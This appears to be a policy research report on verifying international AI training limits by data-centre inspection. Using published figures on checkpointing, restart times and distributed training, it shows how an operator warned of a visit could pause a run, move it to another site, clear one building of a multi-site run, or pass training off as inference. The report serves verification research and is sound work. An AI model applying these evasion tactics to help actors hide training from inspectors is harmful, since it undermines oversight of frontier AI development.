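# Can On-Site Inspections Catch an AI Training Run That Can Be Paused or Moved?

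## What an inspector would be looking for, and why a pause matters

In an on-site inspection, people from another government or an international body visit a place to check whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. States have used such inspections for decades on nuclear material, missiles and chemical plants. Researchers now propose using them on data centers, to check an agreement that would forbid the largest AI training runs or require governments to report them. As of December 2026, neither such an agreement nor an inspectorate exists. The proposals borrow heavily from the older inspection regimes, but an operator can stop a training run before the inspectors reach the machines and restart it after they leave, a problem that is worse for AI than it was for missiles.

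### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model does well on example data. The largest runs use a great many AI chips (processors built for the arithmetic of AI models), wired together so that they can exchange results during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips working for multiple months, and leaves out smaller activity.

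The usual measure of a run's size is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. The largest runs were roughly that size when Wasil, Reed and colleagues published *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Ansari puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, so a fixed threshold in a treaty would soon be outdated.

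A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to continue a run later: the weights, the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts them, and the place the run has reached in its data. Operators save checkpoints regularly because something often breaks in a cluster of thousands of chips. An operator who wants to hide a run can save a checkpoint, stop, and load it the next day on the same chips or on similar ones elsewhere, losing only the work done since the last save. Stopping can take only minutes. A missile in a silo can't be hidden this way, and nuclear material leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, as Baker describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

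### The rules, and the sites they cover

The simplest rule is a ban on training above a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines such a ban with continuous verification at declared clusters of chips. A milder rule requires each party to declare its large runs. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a version in which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation, and failing to declare one would break the agreement. Development could continue under this rule, and the parties would gain warning of each other's progress. Daley asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

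Under a ban, an inspector who establishes that a large run is under way has found a violation. Under a duty to declare, the same run may be legal, and the inspector has to compare it with the declaration. In both cases the threshold is a total that builds up over weeks, but a visit might last only a day, and seeing a hall of busy chips doesn't tell the inspector how large the run is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses compute accounting, in which the operator explains how the chips spent their time and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. On the figures above, the unexplained total would have to be well below 7 million chip-hours, provided that no other site was contributing to the same run.

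Random visits help only with declared sites, which are data centers that a party has reported and opened to inspection. An inspectorate cannot randomly select sites it doesn't know about. To visit an undeclared site, one the party has not reported, it needs a reason to suspect a particular address, such as a satellite image or a tip from an employee.

The nuclear record is mixed. Baker found that a safeguards system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The weapons programs behind those undeclared facilities all came to light, or ended, before they produced a weapon. Baker argues that even false declarations have some value, because they force a cheating state to tell detailed lies that a visit to one facility can expose. For AI, the list of declared sites might have to be long.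 Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centers act as one, so that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a run too large for any one of them. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings.

### Kinds of inspection

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and publishes a glossary of its terms. In a routine inspection, inspectors use a standing right to visit a site, check reports against records, and confirm that nuclear material is where the state says it is. Routine inspections are called scheduled if they follow a calendar and random if their dates are chosen by chance. A short-notice inspection comes with less warning than the agreement normally provides, and an unannounced inspection comes with no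 warning before the inspectors arrive.

A randomly timed inspection surprises the operator only if the notice is also short. The standard notice for a routine nuclear inspection is at least a week, or 24 hours where a facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. The IAEA therefore developed the short-notice random inspection for plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator files operating data in a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, so inspectors can check statements the operator made before knowing of the visit.

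In a challenge inspection, one party demands to visit a particular place because it suspects another party of breaking the agreement there. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this term, and Baker also applies it to the IAEA's "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a state under agreements that allow it, normally on 24 hours' notice. The notice can be two hours or less when inspectors are already on the site for another purpose.

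Wasil and colleagues see a role for periodic and challenge inspections at data centers, and for continuous monitoring, where inspectors stay at a facility full-time. Permanent presence would remove the warning problem at that facility, but it would be intrusive and require considerable staff. The number of visits depends on politics as much as on detection. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, and that neither figure came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban.

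### The inspection clock

Between the choice of a site and the first look at a machine there are five steps:

1. **Decision.** The inspectorate, or a party making a challenge, settles on a place and a time.
2. **Notice.** The inspectorate tells the host state, which tells the operator.
3. **Arrival in the country.** Inspectors cross the border with their equipment.
4. **Arrival at the gate.** They reach the perimeter of the site.
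5. **Access to the machines.** They stand in front of the chips and can begin to work.

Warning time runs from the moment the operator learns of the inspection to the fifth step, so it often differs from the notice period in the treaty. If inspectors give 24 hours' notice, arrive at the gate when it expires, and then spend three hours on escorts and equipment checks, the warning time is 27 hours. If someone also leaked the decision 12 hours before the formal notice, it is 39 hours. Even an unannounced inspection gives the operator some warning while inspectors get from the gate to the machines, because the IAEA's definition covers only the time before they arrive at the site.

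Some of that last stretch has a legitimate cause. Under managed access, the host may shield secrets unrelated to the violation, as long as inspectors can still answer their question, and working out what to cover takes time. For complementary access, the IAEA must also state its reasons and planned activities in the written notice, which would help an operator with something to hide.

In the IAEA's approach to detection, the chance of catching an event depends on how often inspectors look, how long evidence of the event lasts, and whether they recognize what they see. If evidence lasts 30 days and inspectors visit on one random day of the year, the chance that the two overlap is 30 in 365, or about 8 percent. Four independent visits raise it to about 29 percent. But suppose the evidence is the running computation itself, which the operator can stop in ten minutes. If the operator has an hour's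 warning, inspectors will never see the computation, no matter how many times they visit. More visits help only if they burden the operator or if some other evidence lasts longer than the warning time.

### What inspectors can find, and what an operator can do about it

Evidence at a data center falls into three kinds. The first is activity in progress, including the chips' power draw, the traffic between them and the programs they are running. The second is the equipment and its configuration, meaning the number and type of chips and how the operator has wired them together. The third is records of past activity, including logs, saved checkpoints and the written history of a run.

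Wasil and colleagues would have data-center inspectors examine chip identifiers, total computing power, approved chip models, security measures, signs of tampering, chip activity logs and the records of large training runs. Nearly all of this is equipment or records, which inspectors could examine even if the chips were idle. The logs are the weak spot, because Wasil and colleagues think inspections probably won't be able to detect unauthorized training until chips record their own activity, and they name doctored logs as a way to evade an inspection.

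A violator who learns of a visit can respond in three ways. It can pause the run, move it by sending the latest checkpoint to another site and continuing there, or pass it off as work the agreement permits, such as inference (using a finished model to answer requests).

| Response | Activity in progress | Equipment and configuration | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Ends before inspectors see it | Stays in place | Stay unless the operator erases them |
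| Move | Continues out of sight at another site | Stays, unless the chips move too | May leave with the checkpoint; local logs stay unless erased |
| Pass off | Stays visible, under a false description | Stays, and may suit both kinds of work | Have to match the false description |

A violator can defeat a search for live activity by pausing or moving the run, but neither tactic does much against a count of chips or an inspection of cables. Pausing delays the run, while moving it requires spare chips elsewhere, preferably at a site the inspectors do not know about. Nuclear inspectors have faced a tactic similar to moving, in which one plant borrows material from another so that the IAEA counts it twice. They responded by inspecting both plants at the same time or nearly so, which requires knowing where both plants are.

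An operator who passes training off as other work leaves everything in view but tries to mislead inspectors about what they are seeing. The technical evidence is most unsettled for this response. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could accept 20 percent slower training to make it resemble inference. More recently, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulation that a power meter for the whole facility could be used to detect training under seven of eight disguises. An operator can also combine responses by pausing the forbidden run and loading the idle chips with innocent work, so that the hall does not look suspiciously quiet.

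### How ready inspections are

The closest thing to an inspection regime is a voluntary domestic agreement. In September 2026, the US president and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Ansari observes that the rules already in law in the EU and the United States relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats international data-center inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

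The technology for the visits themselves already exists, so it causes none of this delay. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues judged that the expertise for data-center inspections existed and that the open question was what standards to require. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, and physical inspection is the only verification mechanism rated "currently deployable". Ansari notes that it is also labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The rating reflects that people can enter a building and examine the hardware. Establishing what the hardware computed last week is much harder. Ansari also cites an assessment by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding form of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart worry that routine visits may be too infrequent to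 catch an operator moving chips and using them between visits, so they propose leaving cameras behind.

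## How quickly a frontier training run can be stopped and restarted

An inspector can see a forbidden run in progress only by reaching the chips before the operator stops it. Large runs stop several times a day for reasons unrelated to inspections, so operators have published detailed figures on how long stopping takes.

One well-documented case is Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights (parameters). Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers a 54-day window in which the run stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of these stops for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to the training data. Of the 419 unexpected stops, Meta attributed about 78 percent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 stops, GPU memory 72, software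 bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35.

In synchronous training, all the chips work on the same step, exchange results and begin the next step together, so a single bad chip can halt thousands of others. Even so, the run spent more than 90 percent of the 54 days on useful training. It lost less than 130 hours, an average of under 17 minutes per interruption, including diagnosis, restart and repeated work. Software handled almost all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. An operator who paused a run for an inspection would use the same systems to restart it.

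### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint holds the weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts them) and the run's place in its data. According to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), it also holds the step number, the schedule for the size of the adjustments, and the state of the random number generators. Saving the generators' state lets a resumed run continue the same sequence of random choices.

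Most of the space goes to the optimizer. Adam, a widely used one, keeps three numbers for each weight: a high-precision copy of the weight, a running average of the recent signals for changing it, and a running average of their squares. Each number takes 4 bytes, and the working copy of the weight takes another 2. For a model with a trillion parameters:

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

10¹² parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes (TB)

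Published sizes are close to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for the three optimizer numbers of a 70-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks, puts a trillion-parameter checkpoint at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. Slides from OpenSFS (2026) list 18 TB for the trillion-parameter model in the same benchmark.

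These are small amounts of data for a large data center. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes storage servers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that each contain twenty 15 TB drives, so one drive could hold a 14 TB checkpoint. The checkpoint's small size also matters for sending a run to another site.

Stopping and restarting a run need not harm the model. Wan and colleagues found that the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was exactly the same before and after a restart in a production run of a 175-billion-parameter model on 2,080 GPUs.

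### Saving and stopping

To save a training run, the GPUs copy their state into their servers' memory, and the servers then write it to shared storage. Older systems paused training until both stages finished, while newer ones pause it only for the first copy, if at all, and do the slow write in the background. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a way to start the next training step before the first copy is complete. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that background saving every 30 minutes cut total training time by 4 percent for the smaller of two models and 9 percent for the larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the remaining overhead as negligible.

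How long it takes to write a checkpoint depends on the storage. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, by the storage vendor VAST Data, includes a run with 800 billion parameters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a much slower cluster of 504 GPUs. At the fast end, StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports a 2026 benchmark in which storage from Everpure handled a simulated checkpoint of 1.25 trillion parameters.

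| Case | Training pause per save | Write to storage | Reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, 8,960 GPUs (Wan and colleagues) | 0.59 seconds | 51 seconds | 129 seconds |
| 800 billion parameters (VAST Data) | Not given | 3.6 minutes (median) | Not given |
| 504-GPU cluster (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 18 to 31.7 seconds | Not given | 33 minutes (mean) |
| 1.25 trillion parameters, benchmark (StorageReview) | Not applicable | 17.7 seconds | 29 seconds |

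To stop a run cleanly, an operator lets the current step finish, saves the run's state, waits for the write to complete and ends the job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step took about 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of 98,000 GPUs. If storage wrote 14 TB at the speed of the 405-billion-parameter case, the write would take about 135 seconds and the whole stop about two and a half minutes. With storage as fast as the benchmark's, the whole stop would take about 40 seconds. These estimates combine figures from different systems, but even if the longer one were too low by a factor of five, the stop would take only about 13 minutes.

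### Planned stops and crashes

*TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes planned interruptions, where the system has notice, from unexpected ones that crash the training software instantly. After a crash, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats everything since, while after a planned stop it has almost nothing to repeat. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers training a 123-billion-parameter model saved more often than they had for an earlier model and added a way to save current progress before ending a job. The later run lost less work to rollbacks.

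The amount of work lost in a crash depends on how often the operator saves. Meta's 98,000-GPU system writes its state to permanent storage every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is every 33 minutes, so a crash that wiped out the whole cluster's memory would lose about 17 minutes of work on average. The 504-GPU cluster lost 0.98 hours per failure. MLCommons recommends about 20 saves between expected failures, which works out at one every 9.3 minutes for 16,000 chips and one every 1.5 minutes for 100,000. As clusters grow, their operators have to save more often for reliability alone, so they also lose less work in a hurried stop.

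An operator with a few minutes' warning of an inspection can make a planned stop. Even if inspectors somehow arrived with no warning, an operator who cut the power as they entered would lose at most 33 minutes of training on Meta's schedule.

### Loading the run again

Restarting takes longer than stopping, and the time grows with the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues measured the stages at up to 98,000 GPUs:

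1. **Finding machines.** If the job has given all its chips back to the company's internal cloud, getting them again can take up to five minutes. Spare machines kept ready for failures shorten this considerably.
2. **Connecting them.** The GPUs have to set up their communication links, which took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000.
3. **Loading.** Each server starts its software, fetches its part of the checkpoint and runs health checks. This part grew little with scale.
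4. **The first step.** Compiling code and filling the data queue stretch the first step to several minutes, against about 20 seconds for a normal one.

The total came to as much as ten minutes. Setting up the links used to take far longer. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites an earlier measurement of 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs.

A run can restart much faster if the operator keeps the software environment in place. ByteDance engineers often stop runs deliberately to change the code, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long two ways of doing this took. Ending the job and requesting all its machines again took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. Updating the code in place took 46 and 65 seconds, respectively. A violator who left the chips idle during an inspection could use the faster method. One who loaded them with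 innocent work would probably face a delay closer to that of the slower method, about 13 minutes on the larger cluster. That delay comes after the inspectors have left, so it lengthens the pause without making the run easier to catch.

### Recovery systems of 2025 and 2026

ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, kept useful training time at up to 97 percent over a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. It keeps a few tested machines on standby and copies each server's state to other servers, so restarts rarely have to wait for remote storage. In tests, it saved after every step and slowed training by less than 0.9 percent. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts across the company's language-model training jobs, or 17 percent of all incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days because of infrastructure problems and engineers' changes. Inspectors who found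 a stop in a site's history would therefore need another reason to suspect it.

By 2026 Meta had reached 95 to 97 percent useful training time on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. For around 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a failure would occur every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped training for ten minutes, as under the old method, only 8 of every 18 minutes would be useful, or 44 percent. They divided the cluster into 12 replicas, groups of about 8,000 GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on different data. When one replica fails, the other 11 can keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time that the whole cluster was stopped to about three minutes per failure, part of which was due to a bug they later fixed. The failed replica still needs ten minutes to recover, but for seven of those the cluster runs at eleven-twelfths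 of full speed. Useful time then comes to (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80 percent.

Training that can continue with fewer chips is called elastic. Salpekar and colleagues quote a statement from Google that its Gemini training also continues after a local failure, using fewer groups of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Meta spread its 12 replicas over four buildings. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, removing three replicas at once made no distinguishable difference to the model's overall progress for a given amount of data. Elastic systems were built to handle broken hardware, but an operator could probably also use one to clear a building for a visit while training continues in the others at reduced speed. Inspectors would therefore need access to all the connected buildings at the same time.

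A run can also resume on a different number of chips. The ByteCheckpoint system redivides a saved model among the chips as it loads. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter model saved on 4,800 GPUs loaded onto 2,400 in 116 seconds, with its full training state. Loading from 2,400 GPUs onto 4,800 took 401 seconds. Resuming this way is also ordinary practice. ByteDance's platform changed the layout of a checkpoint 1,870 times in six months when resuming the first stage of training.

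### Reinforcement learning runs

The figures so far mostly concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Some chips generate attempts while others may be updating the weights. If the model is learning to use software, each attempt also needs an environment, usually an isolated virtual computer on an ordinary server, where the model can edit files and run programs.

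The looser structure makes some failures easier to contain. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) restarts only the part that updates the weights, while the generation jobs keep working. Stopping everything cleanly is harder, because many attempts are always unfinished. In *Belayer* (2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues note that one training step can take tens of minutes, and the median attempt they measured lasted 461 seconds. Waiting for the step to end would take an operator far longer than the 20 seconds of a pretraining step.

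DeepSeek's engineers have largely removed this wait. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that their scheduler may interrupt any job at any time to give its chips to a more important one. The system therefore records each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, and saves the model's working memory of the unfinished text when a job is interrupted. Throwing away unfinished answers would teach the model to write shorter ones, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later system can stop generating after any token and continue from the same place.

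Environments are harder to save. The files and the running programs both have to match the point the model has reached in its attempt, and copying only the files loses the running programs. Saving and restoring are usually quick. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that one common method takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to save a small virtual machine and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore it. Things outside the machine cause more difficulty. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method that closes existing network connections when it restores an environment, and its checks cannot guarantee that the restored environment will behave identically. Zhou and colleagues exclude tasks that can change outside services, because a local snapshot cannot undo those changes.

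DeepSeek avoids part of this problem by leaving the environments where they are. Huang and colleagues describe how the company moved the programs that manage the attempts off the GPU machines. When a training job loses its GPUs, the platform pauses the environments, and the job reconnects to them later. One unit of the platform has about 160 servers with about 250 TB of memory in total, and it runs around 380,000 environments at its peak. The saved environments of a large run could therefore take up more space than the model's checkpoint, and they may be in a part of the data center that inspectors checking only AI chips would not visit.

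None of this prevents an operator from stopping quickly if it accepts some waste. Discarding every unfinished attempt loses perhaps tens of minutes of work and slightly biases training toward short answers, but the bias from a single inspection would hardly be noticeable in the finished model.

### Two hours, one day and five days

A well-equipped operator needs about one to four minutes to stop a pretraining run. For a reinforcement learning run on a less capable system, an hour is a cautious estimate of the time needed to finish the current step and save its progress.

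With two hours' warning, the first operator could keep training for at least 116 minutes before stopping, and the second for about an hour. With one day's warning, both could train for at least 23 hours, and with five days' warning, for at least 119 hours. Shortening the notice from five days to two hours leaves less time for other preparations, such as moving equipment or altering records, but it doesn't help inspectors see the run itself. To see it, they would have to cut the warning to a minute or two, which in practice would mean already having inspectors or instruments inside the building.

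The length of the visit matters more to the violator than the length of the notice. A one-day visit delays training by a day, plus perhaps 15 minutes for stopping and restarting, whether inspectors give two hours' warning or five days'. Repeated visits could add up to a serious delay.

### What stays in view

Stopping the computation leaves the hardware in place. With eight GPUs per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster, 98,000 GPUs fill more than 12,000 servers. These could not be removed within two hours, and removing them within five days would be conspicuous. The network is also hard to disguise. Meta's Llama 3 cluster connected groups of 3,072 GPUs through layers of switches into a single system of 24,000, and Meta's later network connected several buildings. Inspectors who traced the cables could establish that a site was able to run a very large training job. But if the agreement permits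 some large runs, the same cabling would have a lawful use.

Stopping a run also changes the data center's power consumption. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 16,000 of them can use about 11 megawatts and 98,000 nearly 69, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a data center's consumption can rise or fall instantly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together. Operators already try to smooth these changes to protect the grid. Meta's 98,000-GPU system had a power smoother for this purpose, and it caused a 45-second stall during the recovery test.

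Smoothing makes the drop in power consumption more gradual, but consumption still stays low during the visit unless the operator gives the chips other work. A drop of a few minutes would be weak evidence of a paused run, because these clusters fail often. A drop that began shortly after notice of the inspection and ended when the inspectors left would be much harder to explain, and a meter could record it without inspectors on site.

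## Moving a training run to another data center

A violator that pauses its training run for a one-day inspection loses about a day of training, but it loses much less if it can continue the run elsewhere. It could send a checkpoint to a second site once it receives notice of the inspection. It could also spread the run over several sites from the start and drop whichever one the inspectors visit.

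### Runs that span several sites

Developers already link data centers for commercial reasons. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centers. Lockwood notes in *multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites about 15 miles (24 km) apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with another about 50 miles away.

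*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a smaller Google experiment in more detail. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), which existing connections between data centers can usually provide. The system divides the chips into groups. Each group trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the groups exchange updates in the background. Training this way was more than 20 times faster than training with conventional synchronization over the same kind of link.

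NVIDIA trained a larger model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Training ran at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Dedicated links can be far faster than the ones in Google's experiment. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises one that carries 136 terabits per second (Tbps) over 83 km of fiber.

### Sending the checkpoint

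If the whole run is in one building, the operator has to send its checkpoint elsewhere. For the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model and a 400 Gbps link:

14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.12 × 10¹⁴ bits

1.12 × 10¹⁴ bits / (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 280 seconds

| Link | Time to send 14 TB |
|---|---|
| 136 Tbps (WEKA) | 0.8 seconds |
| 400 Gbps | 5 minutes |
| 100 Gbps | 19 minutes |
| 10 Gbps | 3 hours |
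| 2 to 5 Gbps (Google's four-region experiment) | 6 to 16 hours |
| 0.1 Gbps (a home connection) | 13 days |

These times assume that the operator can use the link's full capacity and that storage at both ends keeps up. With two hours' warning, a 100 Gbps link is ample, but a 10 Gbps link is too slow. With a day's warning, even a 2 Gbps link is enough.

The operator could also send a copy to the second site after every save instead of waiting for the notice. If the run saved every 33 minutes, as Meta's large cluster does, and each copy took 19 minutes to arrive, the second site would never be more than about 52 minutes behind. Keeping an off-site copy would not be suspicious, because it also protects against fire and equipment failure.

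### What the second site needs

Finding chips at the other data center is harder. A run that moves from 16,000 GPUs to 4,000 continues at about a quarter of its speed, so it still loses about 18 hours of progress during a one-day inspection. Keeping 16,000 GPUs idle for inspections would be expensive. The chips alone would cost $400 million at $25,000 per H100, the price Rahman (2026) gives in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* An operator would more likely interrupt other work, such as serving customers, and use those chips for the run that day.

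The chips also have to be compatible. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one small model on two types of TPU at once (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). The slowest group ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers deliberately added further speed differences, but the model did about as well as one whose groups all waited for each other. Mixing manufacturers takes more work. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes a way for the two companies' chips to exchange data directly, without copying it through the servers' main memory. An operator would need to test a switch between manufacturers well before an inspection.

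Training data is a smaller obstacle, at least for text. Rahman expects a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to need tens of trillions of tokens. At 4 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take 80 TB, about as much as six checkpoints, and the second site needs only the part that the run will use during the visit. Images and video take much more space. The software must also fit the saved model onto a different number of machines, which ByteDance's system does routinely. Reinforcement learning runs are harder to move because their saved environments can be larger than the checkpoint.

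### Training with little communication

In ordinary data-parallel training, copies of the model train on different data and average their gradients (the directions for adjusting the weights) after every step. This requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

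DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for a while:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own data.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared weights, and sends the result to every site.

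With *M* sites, shared weights θ, and θₘ for the weights at site *m* after its *H* steps, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

A second optimizer then applies Δ to θ. If *H* is 100, the sites communicate a hundredth as often as in ordinary training. A larger *H* cuts traffic more, but the copies drift further apart and their average becomes less useful. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the reduction on two servers training an 8-billion-parameter model. Synchronizing every 500 steps cut the traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

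Google researchers have since developed two further versions. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids bursts of traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo, the version used in the four-region experiment, also lets the groups train at different speeds. A coordinating program on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever groups are ready, and training can continue even if only one is. A group that drops out can later copy the current state from another group and rejoin. In Google's simulation of eight data centers, this version needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training. Real models trained with it scored an average of 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

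Like Meta's replicas, these groups would let an operator clear one site for a visit. An operator who had spread a run evenly over four sites would lose only six hours of training by clearing one of them for a day. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also tested adding chips partway through a run. They raised the number of groups from 4 to 16 for periods that covered half of the computation, and training took 62 percent of the original time with no loss of quality. A run like this could use chips that are free for a few hours.

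### Covenant-72B and Orion-100B

The largest completed model in these sources that was trained over the open internet is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers who could join or leave at any time. At most 20 copies of the model contributed to each update (16.9 on average), and each copy ran on at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

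The participants synchronized every 30 steps and compressed their updates with a method called SparseLoCo. It divides an update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits per block without compression

131,072 / 896 = 146

Each participant keeps most of what it did not send and adds it to its next update. Compression and infrequent synchronization together cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

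The finished model is roughly as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent and Llama-2-70B scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent and Llama-2-70B scored 84.3 percent. Meta used nearly twice as many tokens. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models also differ in data and training recipes. Better data might have made up for a loss in quality from the training method. Training the same model on the same data in a single cluster would test this.

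Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but is only a demonstration. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the training run lasted about two days and used 48 older A100 GPUs in five US data centers. The run trained three copies of the model, each split across 16 GPUs in different places. The company stopped it after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

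Covenant-72B is far from the frontier. Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and about an eightieth of Llama 3 405B. Figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* imply that Grok 4, the largest run when Epoch AI wrote, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. These experiments are strong evidence that distant sites can train a medium-sized model together, but much weaker evidence that thousands of small sites could train a frontier model. The method doesn't have to work as well for a developer with three or four large data centers, because it has few copies of the model to average and can afford fast links.

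### Can small clusters be left unmonitored?

The draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded developer could train using only clusters below that size. In the simulation, the clusters communicate over 0.1 Gbps connections, and the developer has up to two years.

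The simulator multiplies the chips' total computation by two factors. The first, η, covers the losses from spreading out the work, which come from infrequent synchronization, compression and, usually most of all, averaging many copies that have drifted apart. The second, χ, is a penalty for training a small model on too much data, which happens because each cluster has limited memory:

equivalent computation = total computation × η × χ

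The result is the amount of computation that would produce an equally good model in a single well-designed cluster.

| Target (FLOP, after η) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

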